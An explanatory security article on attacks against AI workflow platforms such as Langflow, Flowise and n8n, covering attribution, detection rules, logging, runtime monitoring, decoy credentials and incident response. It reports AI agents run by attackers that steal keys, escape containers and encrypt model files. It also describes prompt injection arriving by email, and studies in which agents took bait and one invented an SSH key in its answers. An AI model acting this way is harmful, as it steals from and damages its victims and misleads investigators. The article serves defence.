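A shared source address is also the main link between an attack on Langflow and a campaign that used the ARTEX framework. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) described attackers who used ARTEX to search the code-sharing site GitHub for application secrets, which let programs, rather than people, log in to a company's systems. The attackers' AI agents then used these secrets to act inside the companies.

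Four days later, several people posted that VulnCheck had seen someone use an address from this campaign to break into one of its Langflow decoys through CVE-2025-3248. Intruder reproduces their posts. According to one post, the attacker wanted the AI provider and cloud keys that Langflow stores, and found a way to decrypt them on the decoy.

These posts are second-hand summaries of VulnCheck's finding, and they don't give the date of the attack on the decoy. One operator is the simplest explanation if the machine attacked the decoy on the same day it searched GitHub, but if months passed in between, somebody else could have rented the machine by then.

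Even a close match in time shows only that both activities used the same machine. Microsoft refers to "threat actors" in the plural, and several of them could have shared a server. VulnCheck may also have found the match by comparing Microsoft's list of addresses with its own records. Longer lists are more likely to overlap by chance, especially if both contain many proxies and rented cloud machines.

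The choice of CVE-2025-3248 does almost nothing to link the attacks to one operator, and neither does the interest in keys, since so many intruders want them. The address is still a good lead. VulnCheck's records of the decoy may show which programs the intruder ran and where the stolen keys went, and Microsoft could check its own cases for the same programs and destinations.

### Mining proxies and hacked websites

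Wiz saw the same cryptocurrency mining proxy on both its LangChain and Node-RED decoys. A mining proxy forwards the work of many hijacked machines to a mining pool, which combines the work of many miners and divides the earnings. Wiz also saw a large public pool in "multiple campaigns", but anyone can join a public pool, so this is weak evidence that the campaigns share an operator.

The proxy is a better indicator because whoever runs it normally receives the earnings, so an attacker would have little reason to use a stranger's. Miners on the two kinds of decoy therefore probably earned money for the same person, or for customers of the same mining service. Wiz doesn't claim that one operator broke into both, and its list of indicators doesn't include the wallet that received the money. A shared wallet would make a single operator more likely, although someone who buys access from several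 attackers would also send all the earnings to one wallet.

Wiz's list also includes a hacked WordPress site where an attacker stored malware. This is a weaker link than a server that an operator rents, because other attackers could break into the site too, and they may have learned about it from an earlier Wiz report.

### When the visible address belongs to someone else

Source addresses can badly mislead investigators in attacks on CVE-2025-34291, because the requests come from the browser of a Langflow user who opened a malicious page. CrowdSec's *CVE-2025-34291 Exploited in the Wild* therefore warns that the addresses it observed belong to the deceived users. All were in ranges that internet providers assign to homes.

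An investigator who linked attacks through these addresses would mistake one operator who tricked 50 people for 50 attackers, and two operators who tricked the same employee for one.

CrowdSec's explanation fits how the flaw works, but the home addresses don't prove it. Criminals can also buy access to residential proxies, which send their traffic through other people's home connections. If CrowdSec is right, every deceived user was at home, which is a little surprising because many people open Langflow from an office. CrowdSec doesn't give the number of addresses or any evidence from the users' browsers, so proxies remain possible. Under either explanation, the addresses would belong to people other than the attacker.

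CrowdSec isn't quite consistent about this. It concludes that the campaign was probably run "at a professional scale", but admits that it can't confirm the scale. It also recommends using its product to block the addresses that send these requests. If its explanation is correct, a company that did so might lock out its own employee while the attacker moved on to another victim.

The malicious page would be a much better indicator. Browsers normally include the originating website in such a request, so a server that records it may have the address of the attacker's page. The attack also gives the operator a login token that they can use later from another machine. If a session starts at an employee's home and soon continues from a rented server, the server's address is more likely to lead to the operator, though it may be another proxy.

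### Five waves on one decoy

Reiter and colleagues attribute five waves of activity on their mining decoy to one attacker, but don't name an indicator that all five share. The hidden program, its spare copy and the watchdog script of 23 June almost certainly belong together, because they appeared within 16 minutes. The relay software, the tunnel and the miner appeared over ten days in May, which makes one operator plausible. The April break-in is harder to connect, because its only known result was a marker file and nothing else happened for 27 days.

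The link between the waves can't rest on traffic-relaying software. Reiter and colleagues also found such software in their other case, on a different decoy during the same part of May, and they treat that intruder as a separate attacker. If both intruders used the identical program, VulnCheck may have split one operator in two. If the programs only did the same job, they are weak evidence for linking either the two intruders or the waves. File fingerprints could help show which is true, but VulnCheck didn't publish any.

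Several people could also have carried out the waves without working together. Some criminals break into servers and sell the access, so one person may have left the marker in April and another may have bought access to the server in May. Or strangers may have found the same open server. VulnCheck may have unpublished evidence for its choice, such as a wallet or command server that appears in more than one wave, but the published timeline fits either one operator or several.

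### Habits that come from a shared tool

Investigators have long linked attacks by the attacker's working habits, such as preferring certain commands, repeating a spelling mistake or stopping work at the same hour every evening. When an AI agent carries out the attack, many of these habits come from the model and the software around it, so others with the same setup may leave similar traces.

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the framework, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, which Microsoft's naming system assigns to China and North Korea respectively. An investigator who relied on ARTEX's behavior to link attacks could easily mistake groups from different countries for one operator. Microsoft evidently has other evidence that distinguishes them.

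The number of users may be far larger. Researchers found 8,427 ARTEX consoles (the framework's control pages) exposed to the internet, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). About 90% of them first appeared after ARTEX was removed from GitHub. The researchers counted internet addresses, so one person may run several. Some consoles may also belong to people studying the tool. Consoles that aren't exposed would be missing from the count.

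If a third of unrelated attacks show a habit, finding it in both attacks being compared gives a likelihood ratio of at most 3. With the invented 10% starting point, that raises the probability that one operator ran both to at most 25%. Clark notes that JADEPUFFER describes ENCFORGE's abilities inside the program itself, but that many AI-driven attackers do this. The trait may help show that a language model was involved, but it does little to identify the operator.

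Shared habits are still useful for recognizing a type of attack. McCarthy and Ramati of Wiz mention recurring fingerprints of AI agents and nine disclosed incidents in October that Wiz had linked as parts of a trend. That is a much weaker claim than attributing all nine to one operator.

Details that the operator supplies are less likely to come from a shared tool. In its second attack, JADEPUFFER ran ENCFORGE with task labels that seemed to refer to Google's cloud, and Clark thinks the operator was using them to keep track of many targets. If the same unusual label turned up on another victim's server, it would be stronger evidence of a link than many neatly commented scripts. But these labels are short and plain, and an agent could have made them up.

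## Can an attack be recognised in the requests it sends?

An attack can often be recognised in its requests if it needs one that no legitimate user would send and the server's owner records the part that reveals it. The picture-route flaw in Langflow, CVE-2026-33497, easily meets both conditions. Many other attacks on workflow platforms don't, because users of these platforms routinely submit code.

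### Finding the servers first

Defenders cannot monitor a server they have forgotten about. CrowdSec notes that a Langflow server often starts as an internal prototype that "quietly acquired a public IP", and that developers usually run it rather than a security team. After CISA listed CVE-2026-9198 in August, Field Effect's *Langflow vulnerability chain under active exploitation* (2026) recommended asset inventories, checks of what is reachable from outside, and records of who owns each application. These measures complement each other. An inventory may miss a demonstration server that an employee rented, and an outside scan can find that server but cannot identify the person who has to patch it.

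The next step is to compare each server's version with the affected ones. Security software such as Wazuh, a free monitoring platform, can do this automatically, but the published version ranges aren't always reliable. *Langflow < 1.7.0* (xtr0nix, 2026), a public scanner test for CVE-2026-33497, gives the version as 1.7.1 in its description. CrowdSec's *Langflow Authentication Bypas Moves From Disclosure to Live Exploitations* reports a similar conflict over CVE-2026-21445, which let strangers read users' conversations. Langflow's advisory lists 1.7.1 as the fixed release, while NVD lists a test version of 1.7.0. CrowdSec sensibly advises administrators to install the latest secure release and not worry about exactly which version fixed the flaw.

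A version check also can't tell whether someone broke in before the last upgrade.

### How request rules work

Besides its path, a web request has headers, which carry details such as the browser type. It may also have a body with what the sender submits, such as a form or a flow. A request rule describes a combination of these that suggests an attack.

Defenders can recognise an attempt to exploit CVE-2026-33497 from the request path alone. The path points Langflow's profile-picture function to a file outside the picture folder. Loading the login page in a browser does not require any such file.

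A rule for CVE-2026-33017 is harder to write because outsiders have to be able to call the function behind the Shareable Playground. Wazuh's rules assign alert level 8 to any call to the function, level 12 if the call also supplies a node containing Python code, and level 15 if that code includes terms typical of running commands or opening connections. If the shop shared its email flow, every visitor's message would set off a level 8 alert. The level 12 rule is much more useful, since someone chatting with a flow shouldn't be sending code for its nodes.

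Wazuh tested these rules in a lab on Langflow 1.8.2, using an empty flow, a harmless node and a public exploit. Such a test can show that the rules work, but not how many false alarms they would raise on a busy server.

CrowdSec (2025) tests its own rules against known exploits and then against about a million legitimate requests to 185 websites. If a rule matches none of a million legitimate requests, its false-alarm rate on similar traffic is probably below three in a million. However, few of those websites are likely to run Langflow, so a rule that applies only to a Langflow function could pass the test and still flag legitimate requests from Langflow users.

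A rule also works only if it is switched on. Juniper's *HTTP* (2025) describes a network rule for CVE-2025-3248, the code checker flaw. Juniper released the rule on 14 May 2025, a month after the first reported attacks. It rated the severity as critical but did not mark the rule as recommended, so customers who enabled only recommended rules presumably did not have it on.

### What CrowdSec's matches prove

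CrowdSec's rule for CVE-2026-33497 went live on 3 August 2026, first matched a request on 19 August and had matched requests from 275 addresses by 31 August.

Each match is good evidence that a machine at that address tried to read a file it shouldn't. It doesn't prove that the server was vulnerable, or even that it ran Langflow, because scanners send the same request to many kinds of server. Of the organizations that reported matches, 79% were in commerce, and France had the largest share of the reporting machines. CrowdSec points out that this reflects where people have installed its software, not where Langflow is used.

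CrowdSec's data can't establish its claim that the advisory of 20 March "beat the attackers by five months". The rule didn't exist for the first 136 days, and CrowdSec couldn't search old requests for attacks it had missed because, according to its description of its network, members share only which rule matched, when, and the attacking address, not logs.

The 16 days without a match after 3 August are better evidence that attacks were rare, but only on servers in CrowdSec's network. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-33497 (GCVE-0-2026-33497)* (2026) shows that another catalog, KEVIntel, recorded successful exploitation with 70% confidence on 11 August. VulnCheck listed the flaw the same day, so both entries may come from one report.

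Administrators can search their old logs for such requests and check how the server responded. An error suggests that the attempt failed, while a successful response about as long as a signing key is a strong reason to replace the key. A success code alone does not show that the attempt worked, because some servers return an ordinary page with a success code for any path.

### What default logs leave out

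Many administrators put the web server nginx in front of an application like Langflow. The standard log format in nginx's source code includes the sender's address, a username, the time, the request line with its path, the response's status and size, the referring page and the browser. nginx uses this format unless the administrator sets another, according to *Module ngx_http_log_module*.

The standard log format leaves out the request body. It would therefore show an attack on the picture route in full, but for an attack on the code checker or a public flow, it would show only that someone had called the function. Wazuh had to change nginx's settings to record bodies before its rules could look for Python code. The standard log also omits the token that proves a user has logged in. With CVE-2026-21445, that token may be the only difference between an employee's request for a conversation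 history and a stranger's.

Missing request bodies also limit what researchers can conclude. Ullrich (2025), in *Exploit Attempts for Recent Langflow AI Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248)*, described calls to the code checker on decoys as vulnerability scans. But not all the decoys recorded bodies, and Ullrich had only one to examine. That request tried to read the server's list of user accounts, a common way to test whether an exploit works. The other requests may well have done the same, but researchers can't tell from the path alone whether a request was a test or stole keys.

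Recording every request body creates a different danger. The British Home Office's guidance *Securing application logging* warns that logs of whole requests may contain personal data, login tokens and application secrets. On the shop's server, these logs would include visitors' messages and any keys that employees typed into the editor. It would be safer to record bodies only for the few functions that accept code, keep them briefly and restrict who can read them.

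Even a filter that inspects a request's body may not record the text that matched. According to AWS re:Post, Amazon's web filter records the matching text only for rules against SQL injection and cross-site scripting, two older types of web attack. For other rules, the log can show that a request matched without showing the text that triggered the rule.

CrowdSec's original software reads logs, so it can block an attacker only after the server has handled the request. That is too late to protect Langflow's signing key, which an attacker can steal with a single request. To stop that request, a company needs a web application firewall, which inspects requests before passing them to the application. CrowdSec added one partly for this reason.

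### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the shop's server receives 200,000 requests a day, of which 10 are malicious. A rule catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly matches 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10 true alarms and 200 false ones a day, so less than 5% of its alarms are real. Most are false because there are almost 20,000 harmless requests for every malicious one.

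Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* uses this kind of reasoning to argue that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system. Catching the last 5% of attacks would barely change the shop's result.

Examining fewer harmless requests would change it greatly. Only people editing flows need Langflow's code checker, so the shop could restrict the rule to calls to that function from outside its own network. If 30 such calls arrived each day, the 10 malicious ones and 20 from employees who forgot to connect through the company network, a third of the requests examined would be malicious.

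| | All requests | Outside calls to the code checker | The same calls, with more false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests examined | 199,990 | 20 | 20 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| True alarms a day | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False alarms a day | 200 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.5% | 99.8% | 83% |

The figures in the middle column are too optimistic, because employees' calls to the code checker contain code and so resemble attacks far more than requests for pictures do. But even if the rule wrongly matched one in ten of these calls, most of its alarms would still be for real attacks.

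This calculation assumes that all 10 attacks use the code checker. The restricted rule would miss any that used another function. In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in about 30 million alerts from two organizations watched by a commercial monitoring center. Rules that looked for a general sign of malicious behavior should catch more attacks, but they also caused significantly more unnecessary work. So did rules that didn't separate successful attacks from failed ones. The center recorded 42 incidents over the same period, about one per 700,000 alerts, though some of the alerts came from rules that its staff had switched off as too noisy.

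A correct match can still waste an analyst's time. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a monitoring center that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or about 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were failed attempts, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. If the shop's server were patched, all 10 of its "true" alarms would count as failed attempts.

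### Lists of attacking addresses

A server can also refuse requests from addresses that have attacked others. CrowdSec builds lists of these addresses from more than 60 million reports a day, sent by over 300,000 installations. To keep out mistakes and false reports planted by attackers, it lists an address only if at least 50 installations, each with at least six months of accurate reporting, have reported it. It deliberately leaves out attackers who hit one or two machines and disappear.

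This threshold works well against mass scanning but would have done little in the CVE-2026-33497 case. CrowdSec's network recorded 457 reports in twelve days, so at most nine addresses could have collected 50 reports for this attack. The rest could have been on a list only for attacking something else. This is possible because CrowdSec had seen about five in six of the addresses, among those it had on file, before August. But most of them belonged to Amazon's cloud, so an earlier renter may have caused those sightings.

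The lists also vary between users. According to CrowdSec's *Community Blocklist*, free users who regularly report attacks get 15,000 addresses, chosen to match the attacks they report, while other free users get up to 3,000. A small company whose Langflow server is rarely attacked could easily get the shorter list.

CrowdSec advertises "zero false positives", which is hard to believe of any address list. *The Multifractal IP Address Structure* (2025) argues that static lists work badly for addresses that several people share or that pass to new users. CrowdSec removes addresses when reports stop, which helps when an address changes hands but not when people share it. Blocking also goes wrong when an attack uses a deceived employee's browser, as in the attacks CrowdSec saw exploiting CVE-2025-34291.

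Lists can differ on whether the same machine is malicious. *BotScan* (2026) checked 183 live servers used to control botnets of hijacked devices. VirusTotal flagged 144 of them, URLhaus 132 and IBM's X-Force only 30. Some of the gap comes from how the paper counted detections. On VirusTotal, a warning from one security company was enough, while X-Force had to give both a risk score above a threshold and a matching category. Still, an administrator who relied on X-Force alone would have considered most of these servers harmless.

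Teuwen and colleagues found that there is still a reason to keep using such lists, since rules that matched a single known indicator, such as an address or domain name, contributed the most to detecting incidents. But over 90% of the connections at the larger organization were domain name lookups, so this finding probably applies more to detecting infected machines that contact known servers than to blocking attackers before they get in.

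### Attacks that request rules miss

A filter can recognise content only if it interprets it the same way the application will. If the content is encoded or split across several parts of a request, the filter may find only harmless fragments, which the application then decodes or reassembles into a program. Decoding more formats helps, but it takes more processing and can cause new false alarms.

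A bigger problem on these platforms is that legitimate users rely on the same functions that attackers exploit. Someone who has stolen an n8n editor's password can submit an expression just as the editor would, and the request may differ from the editor's normal requests only in what the expression does. Requests sent through a user's browser during an attack also carry a valid session.

Some attacks never pass through the filter on incoming web requests. For example, a prompt injection can arrive in a customer's email, which the shop's workflow fetches from the mailbox. The owner then has to detect the attack by its effects, such as an unexpected process, a changed file or an outgoing connection.

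### Are comments written by AI agents a useful signal?

Clark suggests that the plain-English comments in JADEPUFFER's programs give defenders a new "detection and triage opportunity". However, the operator sent those programs to Langflow encoded, so Sysdig could read the comments only after capturing and decoding the request bodies. A default nginx log would not have contained the comments, because it omits request bodies.

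Comments are also a poor way to pick out attacks on a workflow platform. Employees who write nodes with an AI assistant will submit neatly commented code through the same functions, and Clark doesn't test how often that would cause a false alarm. Comments are much more useful for triage, which means deciding which alerts to investigate first. An analyst who reads that a program is choosing databases to delete knows the alert is urgent. The analyst still can't trust everything in the comments, since there was no evidence for the backup that JADEPUFFER mentioned.

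Comments may not remain a useful signal for long among careful operators. Attackers can leave them out without affecting how a program works, and a new model might write fewer of them anyway. Compiling normally removes comments, and Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* reports that JADEPUFFER's second attack already used a compiled program. Careless operators may keep comments for years. CrowdSec found in 2025 that most bots didn't even imitate a web browser properly.

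Defenders could have noticed JADEPUFFER's first attack without the comments. All of its programs arrived through Langflow's code checker, which no outsider should call. Clark's timeline lists five steps in 54 seconds for the password repair alone, each apparently a separate request. An ordinary log of paths and times would have shown those calls, and an alert rule covering only the code checker could have flagged the operator's first request, before the attack reached the database.

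## What gives an intruder away on the server itself?

The clearest sign of an intruder is often a command shell that the workflow platform started. A sensor on the server can record such programs, changed files and new connections, even when the request that caused them looked ordinary. Security companies call this runtime monitoring.

### Which program started which

Every program running on a Linux server has a parent, normally the program that started it, so defenders can trace a program back through the chain of parents that led to it. When an administrator logs in remotely and opens a shell, the shell's parent is the remote-login service. A command that an attacker runs through a flaw in Langflow traces back to Langflow instead.

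The shop's email flow does all its work over the network, so a shell started by the platform would warrant immediate investigation.

Checking a command's ancestor processes works for many different flaws. Langflow's code checker, n8n's expressions and LiteLLM's connection test have little in common, but a command run through any of them normally has the platform among those ancestors. In the LiteLLM break-in that Microsoft investigated, the gateway started shells and short Python programs that searched for keys and fetched malware. Microsoft's investigators considered this activity the earliest useful lead in the case.

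Microsoft's published search for this pattern has three conditions: the parent must be LiteLLM, RAGFlow or Kestra, the new program must be a shell, a download tool or Python, and its command must contain a term typical of stealing secrets or fetching files. The third condition reduces false alarms but also makes the search miss any shell whose command contains none of the terms. Anyone running Langflow, Flowise or n8n would have to add it to the list of parents first.

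### What is normal on this server?

Some flows start programs for legitimate reasons. A Flowise agent may use an MCP server that Flowise starts on the same machine, and n8n has a node for running commands. Kestra routinely runs shell scripts, so an alarm for every shell would be useless there. In Microsoft's Kestra case, the shell's later actions, such as reading other containers' settings and installing a miner, were better evidence of an intruder.

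Administrators need a baseline, or record of normal behavior, before they turn on alarms. It should list the programs the platform starts, the account and options each one uses, and the flow that needs it. It should also cover the server's usual outside connections, scheduled tasks, SSH keys and containers. A baseline recorded over one week could miss a flow that runs only at the end of each month, such as one that produces invoices.

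If a server is already compromised when its baseline is recorded, the intruder's activity will look normal. Even a month of records with no suspicious activity wouldn't prove that the server was clean, since the miner on VulnCheck's decoy took more than a month to appear. Starting from a fresh installation and adding flows one at a time is safer. Each new flow may set off a few alarms, but the administrator can at least learn from them what employees have connected.

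### Containers, scheduled tasks and missing logs

A program with access to the Docker socket can use Docker to create a container that can reach the host's files. Clark argues that Langflow has no legitimate reason to create containers and recommends an alarm whenever an application uses the socket. This is good advice for most Langflow servers, but some MCP servers on Flowise legitimately run through Docker, so the baseline of normal activity there has to include them.

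A privileged container, which has few of the usual restrictions, is a stronger sign. Clark treats one as a probable escape attempt if it also has access to the host's processes or entire disk. Some monitoring products need similar access, but an administrator installs those. A workflow platform shouldn't request such a container. JADEPUFFER's scripts deleted each container after using it, so a daily list of running containers could easily have missed them all. Docker's event log would be more useful.

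According to the software company ManageEngine, a scheduled task ran JADEPUFFER's check-ins every half hour. Workflow platforms usually schedule flows themselves, so the platform's account rarely needs to create a task in the operating system. It also rarely needs to add an SSH key. But an intruder with access to the editor could schedule a malicious flow inside the platform, and monitoring only the operating system would miss it.

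An intruder can turn off the audit log, which records programs and file changes, as one did on VulnCheck's mining decoy. If the server continuously sends its log to another machine, that machine can raise an alarm when the entries stop, though restarts and network faults will cause some false alarms. The copy also preserves earlier entries if the intruder deletes the originals.

### Connections and model files

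The shop's server normally connects only to the mail service, the model provider and perhaps an order database, so a connection to a mining pool or an unknown address would stand out. Microsoft recommends recording domain name lookups too, because attackers use them to confirm that a command worked and sometimes to send out stolen data in small pieces.

Unusual outgoing connections are harder to spot on a server whose agents browse the web, because their normal destinations change daily. Connections to familiar services can also be malicious. Wiz saw attackers fetch programs from Pastebin, a public site for sharing text, and JADEPUFFER's second command server was in Google's cloud. The Kestra intruder avoided one outgoing transfer by saving stolen data in Kestra's own storage, where anyone with access to the platform could collect it.

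Clark also recommends an alarm for many new files ending in ".locked" in folders that hold AI models, because ENCFORGE adds that ending to each file it encrypts. Another program could use a different ending, so an alarm for rapid changes to many model files would catch more attacks, but employees who convert or move many models may also set it off. Either alarm sounds only after the attacker has damaged some files, so it mainly limits the loss.

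### Recognizing a file by its contents

The tool YARA searches files for combinations of text and other data that analysts have found in malware. Unlike a file fingerprint, a YARA rule can still match a modified program if enough of that data remains.

Clark's rule for ENCFORGE matches a program only if it contains either the start of the public key and a source-folder name, or two of three source-folder names and two of six other phrases, such as part of the ransom note. Requiring these combinations makes a false match on a harmless program unlikely.

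The YARA rule would probably not have caught ENCFORGE when the operator delivered it to a server. The rule matches only Linux programs between 2 and 15 megabytes, and the delivered file was compressed to about 1.5 megabytes. The rule is for the unpacked version, so a scanner must unpack the file first. YARA can also search a running program's memory, but the rule's size limits work only on files. ENCFORGE also deletes itself after running.

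The rule is therefore more useful to researchers searching large malware collections than to the shop. As printed in Clark's article, it also has an extra closing parenthesis, so YARA will reject it.

### Attacks that start no program

Monitoring process ancestry catches attacks that make the platform start an unexpected program. Wiz claims it catches exploitation "regardless of the entry vector", but several attacks on these platforms don't start a new program. A stranger can read Langflow's signing key through the picture route or use a made-up token to query LiteLLM's connected tools. An intruder can also type requests to an agent, as one did on Sekoia's Flowise decoy.

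Attackers can also run code without starting a new program. For example, Python submitted to Langflow can read environment variables and send them over the network. One version of JADEPUFFER's escape script contacted Docker directly from Python. Docker would still have recorded the new container, which is a good reason not to depend on a single kind of record.

Microsoft's RAGFlow case shows that process monitoring can catch some steps of an attack and miss others. At first, the attacker got RAGFlow to contact an outside address through its own web client, and Microsoft saw the connection but no new program. Several days later, the attacker ran Python programs to install code that stole model providers' keys, and process monitoring could have caught that step. Once installed, the code started no programs, so a defender would have had to notice the changed startup file, the outgoing connections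 or someone using the stolen keys.

Wiz's decoys can't show how often monitoring would miss an attack. Wiz inferred its prompt injection cases from new programs, so it could easily have overlooked attacks that started none. The decoys also had no business flows, so they provide little evidence about false alarms. Wiz sells this kind of sensor, and its advice to use one is still sound, but the word "regardless" overstates the case.

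Records from other systems can fill part of the gap. A model provider's logs may show requests from a new address or a sudden rise in spending. Database logs may show that someone copied the whole table of virtual keys, which ordinary gateway traffic shouldn't require. These records help most when the intruder uses the keys elsewhere. An intruder who uses them slowly through the victim's own server can look much like a busy flow.

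### Planted credentials

A planted credential, also called a canary token or honeytoken, looks like a real password or key, but it opens nothing of value and sets off an alarm when anyone tries it. The shop could put a fake Amazon cloud key in its workflow server's environment variables. No flow needs that key, so an attempt to use it would suggest that someone had read the server's secrets, even if they did so without starting a program.

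Intruders already search such places. Digital Matters' *The Langflow Vulnerability Is Not the Story* (2026) reports that the attackers who hit Langflow in late August immediately looked for environment variables named for OpenAI and Amazon credentials. Putting a different fake key in each place would also let the owner identify which place the intruder had read.

In *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers*, Zeltser applies the idea to programmers' computers. A coding agent's settings list the MCP servers it can use, so Zeltser adds a fake one with tempting tools. An alarm goes off when someone connects, and if they call a tool, the alarm includes what they asked for. One fake tool can hand out a planted cloud key, which raises a second alarm when the attacker tries it. The owner's agent reads the same settings and would connect to the decoy every session, so the owner has to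 exclude it from that agent's list.

Planted credentials can't detect an intruder who only installs a miner. They can also miss one who finds a real key first and never tries the fake one.

### Do AI attackers take the bait?

Horizon3.ai's *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), based on a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton, reports that language models chose bait much more often than human testers did. The researchers showed 21 models from ten providers 174 text samples, such as file listings and web server responses. The samples mixed harmless lines, real weaknesses and bait, and each model marked the lines it would attack and those it classed as traps. This produced 10,962 decisions, three for each model on each sample. The comparison group was 47 people from an earlier study.

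The models chose the bait 78.5% of the time, while the people chose it 37% of the time. Even when a model's reasoning described something as a likely trap, the model attacked it 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of cases and chose the bait in 73%, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in only 10% and chose the bait in 68%.

The models also found more of the real weaknesses, 77.6% against 44% for the people. They marked real weaknesses and bait at almost the same rate, so they may just mark more lines of every kind. The white paper gives no marking rate for harmless lines, which would help test this. Marking bait had no consequences for the models, whereas using a planted key in a real attack can end the attack.

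In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, hrbrmstr (2026) points out that each model answered in a single step, without tools or memory, and that the study covered only the search for targets. The study is decent evidence that obvious bait still attracts models, but these limits make it poor evidence that real attackers will trip an alarm 78.5% of the time.

Tests with working agents suggest that the position of decoys matters. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small model a mock data service with a real key exposed on a debugging page. In both sessions with decoys beside that page, the model ignored them, took the real key and copied the records. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model, 20 for each of three setups.

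| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent copied the records | Sessions in which the service blocked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Offered a planted key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the page stopped the theft just as well as replacing its key with bait, but the bait also identified the attacker. Ghifiardi had told the agent where to look, so 19 out of 20 is probably too optimistic for a real network.

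In a separate trial, the service also blocked a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key but used the planted one instead. This weakens the assumption that only attackers touch bait. An automatic block that expires after 15 minutes, as Ghifiardi's did, does less harm after such a mistake than a permanent one.

Larger models also trigger decoys in live tests. *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026) describes 951 attacks by ten models on a test account in Amazon's cloud. In 95.9% of the runs that led to a compromise, decoys gave a warning before the compromise, with a median lead of eight minutes. That is enough time for an automatic block but may not be enough for a sleeping employee to wake up and respond. Brucato's employer, Tracebit, sells such decoys.

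A decoy's warning doesn't stop the attack by itself. In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), seven models reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs with ordinary decoys in place. Adding nine kinds of misleading material, such as false reports and slow fake services, cut this to 13 of 70. The newer model Astra still succeeded in eight of ten runs, and Tracebit says more capable models are harder to deceive.

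In another Tracebit test, telling an attacking model that decoys might exist cut full compromises from 20% to 3%. This seems to conflict with Horizon3.ai's result, but a model that risks losing access has more reason to be careful than one that only marks lines in a text. A careful model may do less damage but also set off fewer alarms.

*Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026), from Thinkst, another maker of decoys, introduces a fake service for internal networks that offers to help visiting agents, then asks about their task and the machine they run on. Thinkst says agents fell for its decoys 100% of the time on its own test networks, but doesn't give the number of runs. One agent invented an SSH key in its answer. The alarm works even when an agent's answers are false, but an investigator trying to identify the operator relies on true ones.

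### After an alarm

One odd event may be an administrator at work, so the first step is to look for another. Microsoft gives more weight to a shell started by a gateway if the shell's command also searches for secrets and the server contacts an unfamiliar address. A privileged container that the platform requested is serious enough to justify disconnecting the server at once.

Disconnecting the server is better than restarting it or deleting its container, because a restart erases memory and deleting a container normally destroys the files written inside it. Memory may hold the only copy of a miner whose files are no longer on disk, as was the case on Wiz's LiteLLM decoys. If the server is a virtual machine, the administrator can pause it and save its memory and disk together. Pausing also stops any encryption in progress, and the saved memory may contain the key.

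Investigators will also want the platform's database with its flows and run history, the lists of scheduled tasks and SSH keys, and the logs from Docker and the web server. Cloud and model providers may delete their records after a while, so investigators should copy those early. They should search back to the first sign of a break-in, which may be weeks before the alarm.

The owner can revoke old credentials immediately but, as the RAGFlow case showed, should enter new ones only on a rebuilt server. The list of credentials to replace includes everything the platform could read:

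- model providers' keys, and a gateway's master and virtual keys
- logins for databases, mailboxes and cloud accounts, including temporary cloud credentials
- SSH keys, users' passwords and API keys for the platform itself
- the encryption key for stored credentials and the key that signs logins

If the intruder could use the Docker socket, the passwords of every other container on the machine belong on the list as well.

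Changing passwords alone won't keep out an intruder who has the login-signing key, which is easy to forget because nobody types it in. Replacing the key invalidates tokens signed with the old one, including the year-long tokens that Langflow's automatic login gave to strangers, and forces everyone to log in again. Connected services may have signing keys too, such as Nacos, which JADEPUFFER took over partly through a default signing key, according to an account of Clark's findings. Where a platform uses one key for both signing and encryption, replacing it can make stored credentials unreadable, but the owner has to replace those credentials anyway.

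### Signals by stage of attack

| Stage of attack | Signal | Data needed | Common false alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Platform starts a shell or download tool | Programs and their parents | Flow or MCP server that starts programs | Code inside the platform's process |
| Installing malware | File matches a YARA rule | File contents | Researcher's malware sample | New, packed or deleted programs |
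| Keeping access | New scheduled task, SSH key or startup code | File changes | Software update or administrator's work | Forged logins and flows scheduled in the platform |
| Reaching the host | Platform uses Docker or requests a privileged container | Docker's event log | MCP server that runs in Docker | Attacks that stay in the original container |
| Hiding | Log entries stop | Copy of the log on another machine | Restart or network fault | Intruder who leaves logging on |
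| Control and theft | Unfamiliar outgoing connection | Connections and domain name lookups | New flow or browsing agent | Theft through a familiar service |
| Using stolen keys | Someone tries a planted credential | Alerts from the service that checks it | Owner's own AI agent | Intruder who ignores the bait |
| Using stolen keys | Unusual use of a real key | Provider's and database's records | Busy period or new flow | Slow use through the victim's server |
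| Extortion | Many model files change quickly | File changes | Employee converting or moving models | Damage done before the alarm |

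## Can a platform built to run users' code be made safe?

No setting guarantees that strangers will never run code on a Langflow, Flowise or n8n server, but an administrator can greatly reduce what they gain from it. Langflow's developers have left much of this work to whoever runs the server, while others expect developers to ship their platforms with safe settings. A platform could also stop accepting free-form code and let users choose only from approved actions.

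### Should the operator or the maker restrict access?

In their security guidance, Langflow's developers describe its user access controls as "designed for usability, not security enforcement". They expect anyone who offers Langflow to several customers to separate the customers' processes, disks, networks and databases. On servers with user accounts, every ordinary user can run code unless an administrator prevents it. The developers call this "expected behavior", not a defect. Flowise's developers similarly describe their Custom MCP tool as "designed to execute OS commands" and blame the danger on weak access control around it, according to their advisory in GitLab's *Flowise has unsandboxed remote code execution via Custom MCP* (2025).

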